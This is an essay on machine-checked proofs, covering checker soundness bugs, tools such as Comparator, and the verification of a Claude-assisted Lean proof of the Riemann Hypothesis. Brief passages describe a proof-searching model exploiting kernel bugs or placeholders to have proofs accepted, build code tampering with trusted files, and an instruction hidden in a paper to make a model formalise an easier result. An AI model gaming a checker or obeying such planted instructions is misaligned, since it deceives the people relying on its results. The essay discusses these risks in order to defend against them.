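- The Lean runtime, which manages memory for compiled Lean programs, adds 24 bytes to each requested array size. If the request is for 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the sum exceeds the largest number that fits in 64 bits and wraps around to 23. The program then receives a tiny block of memory and may write far beyond its end.

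A broader specification could have exposed the first fault. The second was in code that every compiled Lean program relies on, so proving more theorems about lean-zip would not have removed it. The results are still good evidence for verification, since both faults lay outside what the proofs covered.

Other projects prove narrower properties on a larger scale. Nagashima cites work by Anthropic and the company Theorem in which Claude produced Rocq-checked proofs that 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries do not crash, given certain assumptions and limits on the inputs. A function that always returns the wrong answer could pass such a check.

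### Proofs and tests for AI-written code

Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues argue in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* that coding benchmarks should require proofs. If one input in 10,000 triggers a bug, 1,000 random tests will miss it about 90 per cent of the time.

To show this on real software, they wrote Lean specifications for six old bugs in Python libraries that the projects' tests had missed. One function in SymPy was supposed to produce the rearrangements of a list that leave no item in its original place, but it compared each candidate with the sorted list instead of the original. Given [1, 0], it therefore accepted [1, 0] itself, because this differs from [0, 1] in both positions. The Lean specification rules this out, and the corrected code satisfies the specification.

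These bugs were in the libraries' existing code, not in AI-written patches. To test AI-written code separately, Amrollahi and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 to write small Lean programs that meet given specifications. If a program passed the tests, the same model had up to 50 attempts to prove it correct and then up to 50 to prove it wrong.

| Outcome | Claude, Verina (189 tasks) | GPT-5.1, Verina | Claude, VeriBench (153 tasks) | GPT-5.1, VeriBench |
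|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed tests, proved correct | 15% | 19% | 1% | 1% |
| Passed tests, proved wrong | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Passed tests, no proof either way | 60% | 53% | 39% | 28% |
| Failed tests | 5% | 4% | 40% | 34% |
| Did not compile | 20% | 24% | 21% | 37% |

None of the programs that had passed their tests was proved wrong. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that most of the undecided programs are probably correct. The large undecided share reflects how well these models could write proofs more than the quality of their code, and newer systems such as MAESTRO are much stronger.

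Most of the direct evidence of wrong AI-written patches comes from better tests. Amrollahi and colleagues cite UTBoost, in which extra tests generated by a language model exposed 92 wrong patches for SWE-Bench. Proofs could in principle catch errors that even those tests miss, but these experiments do not show how often they would.

### Checking the statement itself

The most direct remedy is for people to read the formal statement. It is usually far shorter than the proof, and many people can compare a famous statement, such as the Riemann Hypothesis, with the textbook version. But a reader also has to check every definition the statement depends on, and needs to know both the subject and Lean's conventions.

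Several tools try to make this reading easier. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a system that links each Lean statement to the matching passage in a paper and lists every condition it added, so that the paper's author can review them. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) introduces LeanTrail, a tool that checks which of a paper's results have complete Lean proofs. It uses a language model only to judge, separately, whether the Lean statements match the paper's.

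Language models can also look for errors, but they raise many false alarms. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on 92 problems, asking about six kinds of error in each. It caught 91 per cent of the errors, but only 24 per cent of the errors it reported were real. It was especially poor at spotting statements that misrepresent the original mathematics. Translating the Lean statement back into English does not solve this, because somebody then has to check the translation too.

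Counterexample search takes less work and is more dependable. Isabelle has long had tools, Nitpick and Quickcheck, that look for values that make a statement false. A similar search can test whether anything satisfies a theorem's hypotheses. For the theorem about least periods, even simple sequences such as 0, 1, 0, 1, … would fail this test, which should make a user suspicious. However, a search cannot find a counterexample to a statement that is true but weaker than intended.

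Sometimes a prover reveals that a formal statement is weaker than intended by proving it too easily. Ammanamanchi and colleagues cite an AI system called Aristotle, which solved one of Erdős's problems because the formal version was weaker than the question he meant to ask. Nobody had noticed the difference until the trivial proof appeared.

Another approach is to write the specification twice and prove that the two versions are equivalent. ProofNet's original version spelled out what it means for a set to be "perfect" (closed, with every point a limit of other points in the set), while a later version uses the definition in Lean's library. Mathematicians would treat the two as interchangeable, but in Lean the equivalence has to be proved. Trying to prove it can expose a mistake in either version. A successful proof gives less assurance if the same person or model wrote both versions, because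 they may share a misunderstanding.

Finally, users can test a specification on examples. It should accept programs known to be correct and reject programs known to be wrong, as the six specifications for the Python bugs do. These tests can also miss faults. The specification for the SymPy function accepts the corrected code and rejects the old code, but it would also accept a function that rejects every rearrangement. Amrollahi and colleagues left this gap deliberately, to capture only the one bug. A model asked to satisfy that specification could write a function that never returns anything.

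## Errors in proof checkers, and how the Riemann Hypothesis proof was checked

Even a proof of the right formal statement is worthless if it passes only because of a fault in the checker. Checkers are ordinary programs, and in 2026 serious faults became known in both Rocq and Lean. Mathematicians therefore did much more than run Lean once when a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann Hypothesis appeared that November.

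### The faults of 2026

A single soundness bug can be enough to make a proof checker accept any statement, because every statement follows from False. Bugs that make a checker crash or reject valid proofs are much less serious.

In 2026, people working with Claude found seven soundness bugs in Rocq, and Lean's developers issued fixes in July and September. The most awkward case was a false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that passed both Lean and an older version of nanoda, an independent checker. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. Following the usual advice to run a second checker might not have caught the error.

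After a kernel bug is fixed, checking older proofs again can remove the doubt it raised about them. Lean and Rocq store proofs as terms, so users can run the repaired kernel over an existing library, and valid proofs should still pass.

Mathematicians probably seldom run into a soundness bug by accident, since ordinary arguments use parts of the kernel that many other proofs have already used. The risk is greater when a model searches for proofs, because it may try huge numbers of inputs, and any proof the checker accepts counts as a success, even one that exploits a bug. The Rocq bugs show that a model can help find such faults when people ask it to look for them. A model searching only for a proof might also come across one.

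An incomplete proof can compile even when the proof checker has no bug. A Lean file that contains the placeholder `sorry` compiles with a warning instead of an error, so successful compilation is weak evidence that a proof is complete. One audit of 44 compiled proofs rejected 19 because they relied on a placeholder. The warning is easy to miss in a project with thousands of files, and a theorem can depend on an unfinished lemma in another file without containing `sorry` itself.

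### Checking a proof from an untrusted source

Users can combine several defences, each of which has its own blind spot:

| Step | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| List the axioms | Placeholders and added assumptions | A list that the project's own code has falsified |
| Compare the theorem with a trusted statement | A changed theorem or definition | A mistake in the trusted statement |
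| Build in isolation | Attempts to alter files or tools outside the build | Tampering with the build's own output |
| Export the proof | Misleading notation and malicious source code | A fault in the export program |
| Re-check with independent checkers | A bug in one kernel | A bug that all the checkers share |
| Prove a checker correct | Coding errors and flaws in the logic | Faults in the compiler, the hardware or the assumptions of that proof |

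**Axioms.** Lean's list of the axioms a proof uses exposes placeholders, and it can also show that a proof written in good faith is conditional. On 29 November, the company Axiom Math announced an extension of the Riemann Hypothesis proof to a wider family of functions. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, an independent check confirmed that the code builds and uses exactly three additional axioms, all of which the company had declared. Lean has therefore verified only that the result follows if these axioms are true. They stand for theorems in the published literature, and somebody still has to confirm that they match the theorems cited.

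**A trusted statement.** A theorem can have the right name and the wrong content. For example, a project could define "Riemann Hypothesis" to mean something easy and then prove that. A tool called Comparator guards against this. As its documentation on Reservoir, Lean's package index, explains, the user writes a trusted file that contains the theorem without a proof. For the Riemann Hypothesis, the file could be as short as this:

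```
import Mathlib

theorem target : RiemannHypothesis := sorry
```

Here `sorry` is harmless, because the file only specifies what the other party has to prove. That party supplies a second file with the same theorem and a real proof. The user also lists the permitted axioms, normally Lean's standard three. Comparator builds the second file in a sandbox, which restricts what the running code can reach, and exports the result for checking. An optional setting adds a check with nanoda.

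The comparison has to include the definitions behind the statement. Otherwise a project could redefine the zeta function and leave the visible line unchanged.

Comparator's guarantee also assumes that the user has not already compiled the untrusted file. Code that ran during that build could have altered the trusted file, in which case Comparator would check for a proof of the wrong theorem.

Lean users had wanted an official tool for this purpose. In a May 2025 discussion in the *Zulip Chat Archive*, Jason Rute pointed out that similar programs by two volunteers had no official support and might rely on buggy components. He proposed a tool that would check exported proofs in a trusted kernel and track the axioms they use.

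An export file contains the names, types and terms that the kernel would receive, as plain data. Nothing in it runs, so code hidden in the source files can no longer interfere with the checking. People can also check the file without building the project. However, export files can be large. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, takes up 5.9 gigabytes in this form.

### How independent are independent checkers?

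Programmers have written versions of Lean's kernel in several languages, so, according to Hindustan Times, a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another. Lean's developers (2026) argued in a June talk that disagreement between two kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. Agreement between kernels is harder to interpret, as the Collatz case shows.

Suppose each of three checkers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of accepting a particular invalid proof. If their faults are independent, the chance that all three accept it is one in a billion. But if there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fault common to all three, the overall risk is about 1 in 10,000. Adding a fourth checker with the same fault would hardly change this.

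The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test of Lean checkers, offers some evidence about shared faults. In late November 2026, it had 36 entries, written in languages including Rust, Haskell, COBOL and the typesetting language TeX. It ran them on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. Nine entries accepted at least one invalid proof. Six entries, written in five programming languages, accepted the same invalid proof.

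These six checkers did not all fail independently, since two are versions of the same checker and another two have nearly the same name. Even so, the case suggests that rewriting a checker in another language is not enough to make it independent. Authors may copy a design or misread the same rule. They also tend to treat the official kernel's behaviour as correct by definition, so they may reproduce its mistakes.

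AI-written checkers could add another common cause of errors, because if Claude writes both a proof and a checker, the same misunderstanding of Lean's rules could affect both. An agent running on Claude wrote all of one entry in a new language called Vow. That checker accepted two of the invalid proofs, although Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes it as "sound-by-construction on what it accepts".

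The official kernel and nanoda rejected all 97 invalid proofs. Three other checkers that are important for the Riemann Hypothesis proof, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron, accepted none of them. This is reassuring, but the tests can only cover faults that somebody has thought of. Before the Collatz disproof appeared, Lean and nanoda would also have passed a test suite that didn't include that kind of proof.

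### Proving that a checker is correct

A proof about a checker's code can rule out unknown bugs, which testing cannot do. Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* describes a complete checker for Lean 4 written in Lean. The checker ran 20 to 50 per cent slower than the official C++ kernel, but people can state and prove theorems about its code in Lean itself.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' joint statement, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reproduces, describes a formal proof, relative to set theory, that the checkers con-leche and con-ron cannot accept a false proof. This guarantee depends on set theory, just as the consistency of Lean's type theory does.

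If Lean's rules allowed a contradiction, every checker that implemented them correctly would accept it, so adding more ordinary checkers would not expose the problem. A proof relative to set theory addresses faults in both the rules and the code.

The guarantee applies in one direction only, so con-leche and con-ron may fail to accept a valid proof. In the Arena, each gave no verdict on six of the 150 valid proofs and three of the 97 invalid ones.

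As with Philipp's certificate checkers, users still have to trust the compiler, the hardware and the statement of the theorem about the checker. Somebody also has to check the proof of that theorem. Con-leche is a Lean program, and the Arena's valid test files include a large one called con-leche, so its correctness proof is presumably in Lean too. If so, a bug in Lean's kernel could have caused it to accept a faulty proof that con-leche is correct. But several other kernels also accept the file, and for a false theorem to be accepted, a mistake in con-leche would have to coincide with a mistake in the proof about it.

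### Alpöge's proof

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page note on his website announcing that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. The note came with a Lean library of about 17.4 million lines in 175,187 files, but no conventional paper. According to HeadTopics' summary of the note, the work began in earnest on 6 October, he and Claude made the breakthrough on 15 November by combining several methods, and a day later they had also proved a generalised version.

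Alpöge started from an argument that Sergei Stepanov found in 1969 for a simpler setting, in which polynomials play the role of whole numbers. Stepanov's method limits the number of certain points by constructing a polynomial with a repeated root at each of them. A polynomial of degree d has at most d roots, counting repeats. If it has a root of multiplicity m at each of N points, N is at most d/m, so a high multiplicity gives a tight limit.

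Repeated roots show up in a polynomial's derivatives, but whole numbers have no derivatives. Alpöge's substitute was a chain of transformations called theta lifts, each of which imitates multiplicity. thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Alpöge crediting Claude with suggesting the chain's length, which was √X for a weighted count of the primes up to X.

He did not claim to understand the whole argument. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he warned in a footnote that his account of the parts Claude had worked out "might make zero sense", because he had drawn it from a machine-written summary. He expected the Lean code to settle any doubt. Most proofs get some assurance from an author who understands every step, but nearly all the assurance for this one had to come from the formal check.

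The note also mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge explained three days later had been a joke. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* quotes him as conceding, "The Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles". Unnecessary material makes a proof harder to study but does not invalidate it.

### The statement in Mathlib

The Riemann zeta function is defined on the complex numbers, which have the form a + bi, where i² = −1 and a is called the real part. When the real part of s is greater than 1, the function is the sum

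```
ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …
```

This sum diverges for other values of s, but the function has exactly one smooth extension, in the sense used in complex analysis, to every complex number except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which are called the trivial zeros. The Riemann Hypothesis is that every other zero has real part 1/2. The positions of the zeros determine how much the number of primes up to x can differ from a smooth estimate, and the hypothesis is equivalent to this difference being about as small as possible.

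Mathlib already contained the hypothesis as a definition:

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1),
    s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if s is a complex number other than 1, zeta is zero at s, and s is not one of the trivial zeros, then the real part of s is 1/2.

Several details of the Lean statement could have gone wrong. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so `n + 1` makes the list of trivial zeros begin at −2. Without the line excluding these zeros, the statement would be false, since −2 is a zero and its real part is not 1/2. In Lean's natural numbers, 1 / 2 is 0, because division there rounds down. But `s.re` is a real number, so Lean treats the right-hand side as a real number too, with its ordinary value. The condition that s is not 1 is there because Lean gives every function a value everywhere, even where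 mathematicians leave it undefined. This condition makes no difference, because Mathlib's value for zeta at 1 is not zero.

Most of the content is in the definition of `riemannZeta`. If it used the infinite sum alone, Lean would assign the value 0 wherever the sum diverges. Then 1/3 would count as a zero with the wrong real part, and the hypothesis as stated in Lean would be false. Mathlib's definition is of the extended function, and the library includes proofs that it equals the sum when the real part of s is greater than 1 and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Only one function has both properties, so a reader who trusts Lean can rely on these two theorems without studying how the definition works.

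*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that produced this part of the library. The project also covered Dirichlet L-functions, a family of similar functions that includes zeta, and used them to prove Dirichlet's theorem, which implies, for example, that infinitely many primes end in 7. A serious mistake in the definitions would probably have surfaced during that work.

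The paper appeared more than a year before Alpöge's proof, so the formal statement was already public, and he and Claude could not have adjusted it to make their task easier. If Claude had written the definition of zeta along with the proof, experts would have had to search 17 million lines for subtle changes in meaning. Instead, they could compare the theorem with a few lines that other mathematicians had already examined.

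### What the checks covered

The Lean and Mathlib communities published their joint statement on 21 November. It uses four criteria from a post on the Xena Project blog dated 12 November, eight days before the proof's release, so nobody chose them to suit this case. The communities gave these grounds for considering them satisfied:

- **The statement is correct.** It is Mathlib's `RiemannHypothesis`, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
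- **The library compiles.** Dozens of people built it without errors and obtained the same export file.
- **The code proves that statement.** The community wrote a file that imports only Mathlib and contains the hypothesis. Two independent tools, Comparator and a comparison mode of con-leche, confirmed that the library's theorem is the same.
- **The proof is valid.** The official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several checkers by other programmers accepted the exported proof.

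Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, kept a public log of his own checks. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), all 175,187 modules compiled and then passed a replay in Lean's kernel. A replay sends the compiled definitions and proofs through the kernel again, which would catch anything that had entered the compiled files unchecked. The five main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms.

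Sutherland's log also records an independent rebuild on a machine with no network connection. According to Enter.co, the rebuild reproduced the 61.5-billion-byte export file exactly. This is good evidence that people on different computers were checking the same proof, and that the result did not depend on something the build had fetched or altered.

Both nanoda and con-leche accepted the complete export. HeadTopics reports that Lean4lean accepted every module, although five passed only after Sutherland raised the checker's limit on computation steps. The limit stops a check from running indefinitely, so reaching it does not mean a proof is wrong. On 22 November, two of his runs of the official kernel on the complete export had not finished, but that kernel had already accepted each module separately.

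Enter.co names nanoda and con-leche as the checkers that come with a proof of their own correctness. The joint statement names con-leche and con-ron, and does not mention nanoda. The difference matters because an older version of nanoda had accepted the Collatz disproof. Nanoda's verdict is still useful as a separate test, but it does not have the same guarantee.

Checks on the theorem's consequences provided another kind of evidence. HeadTopics reports that Sutherland also looked at whether the proof could be used to derive other statements equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis. Root.cz reports computer-checked consequences about the distribution of primes. If the formal statement had been weaker than the real hypothesis, somebody would probably have got stuck deriving the real hypothesis's familiar consequences.

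The joint statement certifies only the Riemann Hypothesis. Sutherland's checks also covered the generalised version for Dirichlet L-functions, but not the broader conjectures about other L-functions that sometimes go by a similar name.

Together, these checks leave few ways for the formal theorem to be wrong. A bug in the official kernel would not be enough, because con-leche and con-ron also accepted the proof. Lean's logic could be flawed only if there were also a flaw in the set theory used to justify those two checkers, or in the justification itself. Most of the remaining possibilities are faults in what the checks shared. For example, all the checkers read the same export, so an error in the export program could have affected every result. But the program would have had to turn an invalid proof into a valid one, or distort the trusted statement and the theorem in the same way so that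 they still matched, and neither seems at all likely.

### The shorter proof

Within days, volunteers started a project called rh-trim to map and shrink the library. According to IT之家's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, they found that the final argument takes up 6.6 per cent of the code. The rest builds the mathematics the argument needs, much of which Mathlib did not have. Deleting everything the main theorems never use would have removed only about 8 per cent of the code, and the trimmed version never compiled.

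The project also ran other checkers, including Tenet (written in C#) and the related tenet-jvm (written in Java). Both accepted the whole proof. Tenet's acceptance is stronger evidence because in the Arena it rejected all 97 invalid proofs, while tenet-jvm accepted one.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released two much shorter versions. People suggested directions, and Claude wrote all the code and documentation.

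| Version | Lines of code | Total lines | Files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | about 15 million | 17.4 million | 175,187 |
| Readable | about 300,000 | 477,000 | 801 |
| Compact | about 76,000 | 113,000 | 792 |

Press reports compared the original's 17.4 million total lines with the compact version's 76,000 lines of code, which leaves out comments and blank lines. By total lines, the compact version is about 150 times shorter. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful cloud machine, while the compact version takes one or two hours on an ordinary 12-core computer that already has a compiled copy of Mathlib.

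According to Sernau's brief account of the method, he and Claude replaced definitions with their contents until they had one long, flat proof, looked for steps to simplify, and then packed the result into definitions again. This exposed repetition across files, which they then removed. Some parts needed completely new arguments.

Lean's kernel, Comparator, nanoda, con-leche and con-ron all accepted the new code, which uses the same three axioms. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, announced on 26 November that he had finished checking the compact version and that the software had found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Sutherland's checks also went well.

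A second formal proof adds some assurance. If an obscure checker bug had let the original pass, the invalid step would have had to survive a rewrite that removed more than 99 per cent of the code, or the new version would have had to pass because of a different bug. The two proofs are not independent, however, because the shorter one came from the longer one and Claude wrote both. A more important benefit is that people can now realistically study the argument, although when Sernau's team released the shorter proof, no mathematician had read it from beginning to end and it had no accompanying paper.

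Rubinstein, with help from Claude and two other AI systems, has produced an incomplete 265-page draft of a written account of the proof. Two other expositions run to 1,155 and 1,687 pages. Root.cz reports that AI did much of the work on these longer texts and that nobody has independently reviewed them in full. By the start of December, readers had raised minor points about terminology and technical details, but nobody had documented a substantive error in the proof.

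### The Clay Institute's position

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which include the Riemann Hypothesis. On 22 November, the day after the joint statement, its website still listed the hypothesis as unsolved. The institute considers a prize only after a solution has appeared in a qualifying publication, at least two years have then passed, and mathematicians generally accept the result, so the listing was not a judgement on Alpöge's proof.

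Passing Lean's checks meets none of these conditions, although it may help with the last one. Alpöge has said he wants to understand the argument and "to write it properly". Even if a qualifying journal had published a paper on the day of his announcement, the institute could not have considered a prize before November 2028.

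## What a machine-checked proof entitles us to believe

When the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, nobody had read it from beginning to end. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued since the 1970s about whether a proof that nobody has read in full is a good reason to believe a theorem. Most of their arguments were about other proofs and programs but apply to this one too.

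### Belief as a social process

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that mathematicians do not believe a theorem just because somebody has written down a proof. They discuss the proof with colleagues, referee it, simplify it and use the theorem in their own work, and they come to trust the results that survive. A proof that a program is correct gets no such treatment, because it is long and dull and concerns a single program that will soon change. De Millo and colleagues therefore thought that a programmer whose computer printed "VERIFIED" had little reason to feel reassured.

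Review by other mathematicians does find errors, though sometimes late. When Wiles announced his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, newspapers around the world reported it as settled. A reviewer then found a serious flaw, which Wiles took another year to repair, according to Live Science's *Proof by intimidation*. Mathematicians also accept proofs that no single person understands. Kevin Buzzard told Live Science that in some papers with 20 authors, each author understands only their own part.

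The argument has much less force against a proof that a kernel has checked. Mathematicians had to read proofs because they had no other way to find mistakes, and they could miss mistakes in long, dull proofs when their attention lapsed. A kernel applies the same checks to every line, however long the proof is. People still scrutinise what the kernel's result depends on. In the Riemann case, they had already used Mathlib's definition of the zeta function to prove other theorems, and they had written competing checkers and tested them against each other.

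De Millo and colleagues' argument still holds for anything that no program checks, such as a specification that hardly anyone outside a project reads. It also applies to prose proofs, which models now write faster than people can read them. Terence Tao told Live Science that readers could once recognize bad mathematicians by their bad writing, but that AI "has broken that signal".

Human review and machine checking can work together. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes an August 2026 proof by Claude that more than 66 per cent of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2. The previous record was about 42 per cent. Mathematicians read and condensed the argument, reviewers looked for gaps, and Lean checked a formal version. A later, independent proof reached the same bound by a different method.

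### Whether a computer proof is an experiment

The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in the 1970s, using a computer to check far more cases than a person could. In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that this made the theorem a different kind of knowledge. Mathematicians normally know a theorem by following its proof, which requires no observations of the world. One step of this proof was a report that a computer had produced a certain result. Anyone who accepts the theorem therefore relies partly on evidence that the computer works.

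Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians, one of whom is a genius called Simon. Simon proves many results that the others can follow, then announces some that they can't, and they begin to accept "Simon says" as a justification. Tymoczko thought appealing to a computer was logically similar, although we have better grounds for trusting computers.

Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied in 1980 that many traditional proofs also contain calculations, and that a reader who accepts such a proof relies on somebody having done the calculations correctly. If this reliance makes knowledge empirical, much of mathematics was already empirical before computers.

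Tyler Burge gave a more ambitious reply in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998). He distinguished what a belief rests on from what merely makes it possible to hold it. Someone who reads a long proof needs eyesight and memory, but "my eyes are working" is not a premise of the proof. Burge thought reading a computer's output could play the same role. On his view, people are entitled to accept an intelligible message presented as true, without first collecting evidence about its source, unless they have a reason for doubt. A computer's report could then give someone non-empirical knowledge of a theorem.

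This entitlement is easy to lose with language models, because they write intelligible mathematics whether or not it is correct, and anyone who knows this has a reason to doubt what they write. The kernel bugs of 2026 gave people a smaller reason to doubt checkers, and mathematicians answered it with evidence by running repaired and separately written checkers on several machines. A defender of Burge could say that this evidence only removes the doubt and does not become part of the justification. Even so, nobody who knew about the bugs could responsibly have ignored them, so Tymoczko was right that users need to know something about the machine.

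This conclusion concerns how a particular person knows the theorem, and does not make the theorem itself uncertain or experimental. People can know the same fact in different ways. For example, one person may know that p and q implies q and p by working through the proof without a machine, while another has only heard that Lean accepted the proof and so depends on the machine.

### Proofs about physical machines

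In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), James Fetzer shared De Millo and colleagues' scepticism about program verification but did not think the missing social process was the decisive problem. A program can be a mathematical object, about which people can prove theorems, or a set of instructions that makes a physical machine do something. A proof about the mathematical object cannot guarantee what the machine will do, because chips overheat, memory cells fail and manufacturers make mistakes. Only observation can show that a particular machine behaves as the mathematics assumes.

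The proof about the loop that adds the numbers from 1 to n assumes that whole numbers can be as large as necessary. If a programmer rewrites the loop in C with ordinary 32-bit integers, the largest possible value is 2,147,483,647. The sum still fits for n = 65,535, but for n = 65,536 it should be 2,147,516,416, and most machines would give a negative number instead. A verifier that models C's rules would find this problem, since it comes from an inaccurate description of the arithmetic, but no verifier could predict when a memory chip will fail.

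Many people who worked on verification objected that they had never claimed otherwise. Engineers also calculate the strength of a bridge from a model of steel, and the calculation is useful even though a particular beam may be defective. Fetzer's point is correct and a good reason not to describe a device as proved safe. The proof is still worth having because it removes a large class of errors that no amount of testing could rule out.

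Fetzer's argument applies to the claim that a kernel accepted a certain file, because that claim is about a physical computer. It does not affect the truth of the Riemann Hypothesis, which is not about machines. A stray memory error could in principle turn a rejection into an acceptance, but to go unnoticed it would have to happen again whenever somebody repeated the check on another machine.

### The argument that models cannot justify theorems

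In *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, Tanswell and Berg argue that a proof from a language model cannot give proper mathematical justification, however reliable models become. They compare a highly reliable model to the Miller–Rabin test, which checks whether a large number is prime using randomly chosen smaller numbers, called bases. A number that is not prime passes for at most a quarter of the possible bases, so its chance of passing 40 times in a row is below one in a trillion trillion. That is far smaller than the risk of a mistake in a long published proof. Yet mathematicians do not count passing the test as a proof, so something other than reliability must matter.

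Tanswell and Berg's main argument adapts a puzzle about rules that the philosopher Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein's work. Kripke defined "quus", an operation that agrees with "plus" for all the sums anyone has done so far but gives different answers for some larger numbers. Any finite set of correct sums fits both plus and some operation like quus. A model learns from finitely many examples, so it may have learned a pattern like quus, and its past success cannot rule this out. In one of their examples, a model answers 4 to 2 + 2 everywhere except on the 1,389th line of a proof, where it answers 5.

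People also learn from finitely many examples, but Tanswell and Berg reply that people share a biology and a culture, and that long experience shows they rarely extend a rule in different ways. Models already fail where no mathematician would, so Tanswell and Berg consider the danger practical and not just theoretical.

They then consider two ways of checking a model's proofs. In the first, the model does the creative work and a person checks it for mistakes. The writer Cory Doctorow calls this a "reverse centaur", in contrast to a centaur, where the machine assists the person. Mathematicians often check a proof by looking at its overall plan and the places where colleagues tend to make mistakes. But a model can make mistakes anywhere, including in routine passages, and its fluent style hides them. As models improve, errors become rarer and readers pay less attention.

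Before a proof assistant can check a prose proof, a model usually has to translate it into a formal language. Tanswell and Berg point out that the proof assistant may then reject the proof because of an error in the translation, and that a proof it accepts may be trivial, circular or about a different theorem. Somebody could also hide an instruction in a paper telling the model to formalise an easier result. To prevent this, people have to inspect the formal version, which puts them back in the position of the reverse centaur.

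### Why the origin of a proof does not matter

The best reply is that a proof's validity does not depend on how anyone found it. If a model writes 2 + 2 = 5 on line 1,389, the kernel computes 2 + 2, gets 4 and rejects the line. The puzzle about quus gives us a reason not to predict that a model's next proof will be correct, but we don't need that prediction once a kernel has checked the proof.

Tanswell and Berg accept that "a proof is a proof" when people can check it in the usual way. They also quote the computer scientist Talia Ringer, who argues that a model's unreliability does not matter if it writes formal proofs of theorems that people have already stated. Their objections about translation do not apply to her argument. When people fix the formal statement in advance, as they did in the Riemann case, the formal proof does not have to match any prose proof, and Comparator would detect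 a switch to an easier theorem.

The comparison with the Miller–Rabin test also fails, because the value of a test result as evidence depends on how it was produced. The number 2,047 passes the test with base 2, although it equals 23 × 89. A record that a number passed is therefore good evidence that it is prime only if someone chose the bases at random, and the record alone cannot establish that. A formal proof contains all its steps, so it is equally good whether a model found it by luck, by a deviant rule or by copying.

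Following a proof arguably gives a person a special kind of justification that relying on a kernel's verdict does not. Whether someone has that justification depends on the proof's length and on whether they read it, not on who wrote it. If a model writes the one-line proof that p and q implies q and p, anyone who reads it can follow every step. But hardly anyone can follow the whole classification of finite simple groups, a human proof that runs to thousands of pages across many papers. The mathematicians involved believe it contains errors but expect all of them to be fixable.

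Tanswell and Berg's warnings are sound for proofs that no kernel has checked, and most of the main results in OpenAI's 722 manuscripts had no Lean proof. In the Leiden Declaration of June 2026, a group of mathematicians similarly complained that plausible AI arguments are hard to tell from correct ones, according to The Indian Express' *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use*. The warnings also apply to kernel-checked proofs when a model writes the statement or the definitions.

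### Whether the difference is only one of degree

Having one computer check another's work can sound circular, as Hindustan Times remarked. In *About Trust and Proof*, Al Wardani, Chaudhuri and Miller argue that "proof requires trust", reversing the usual idea that trust requires proof. Formal proofs are so large that only programs can check them, and both the programs and the computers running them can go wrong. In the 1990s, for example, some of Intel's Pentium processors divided certain numbers incorrectly. The mathematician Thomas Nicely discovered the fault through errors in his work on prime numbers.

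On this view, a checker has a small chance of being wrong and a language model has a larger one. As models improve, the gap may shrink until it no longer matters. The argument is right if the question is only how confident to be in a single verdict, since a model might one day make fewer mistakes than a badly written checker.

Kernels and models still differ in how people can show that they made a mistake. Lean's rules determine which proofs a kernel may accept, so accepting an invalid one is a definite error that anybody can demonstrate. A model's training rewards probable or successful text, but no comparable rules specify which tokens it should produce. If a model wrongly approves a proof, people can only show this by checking the proof another way.

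An exact standard also makes faults easier to find and repair. Engineers traced the Pentium fault to missing entries in a table that the chip used for division, and they could calculate the correct values. After programmers repair a kernel, they can use it to recheck every stored proof. Developers can retrain a model that made a mistake, but retraining changes a huge number of weights. It may create new errors elsewhere, and nobody can yet prove that the old error will not return in a slightly different setting.

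Comparing separately written checkers can also expose faults in them. If one kernel accepts a file and another rejects it, programmers can find the first definition or theorem on which they differ and work through the rules by hand. When two language models disagree about a proof, their weights can't be used to settle which is right. Al Wardani and colleagues mention Dedukti, whose logical core is small enough that a sceptic could write a new checker for it. Their own system lets people sign a claim that they have checked a theorem, so that others can see whom they are trusting.

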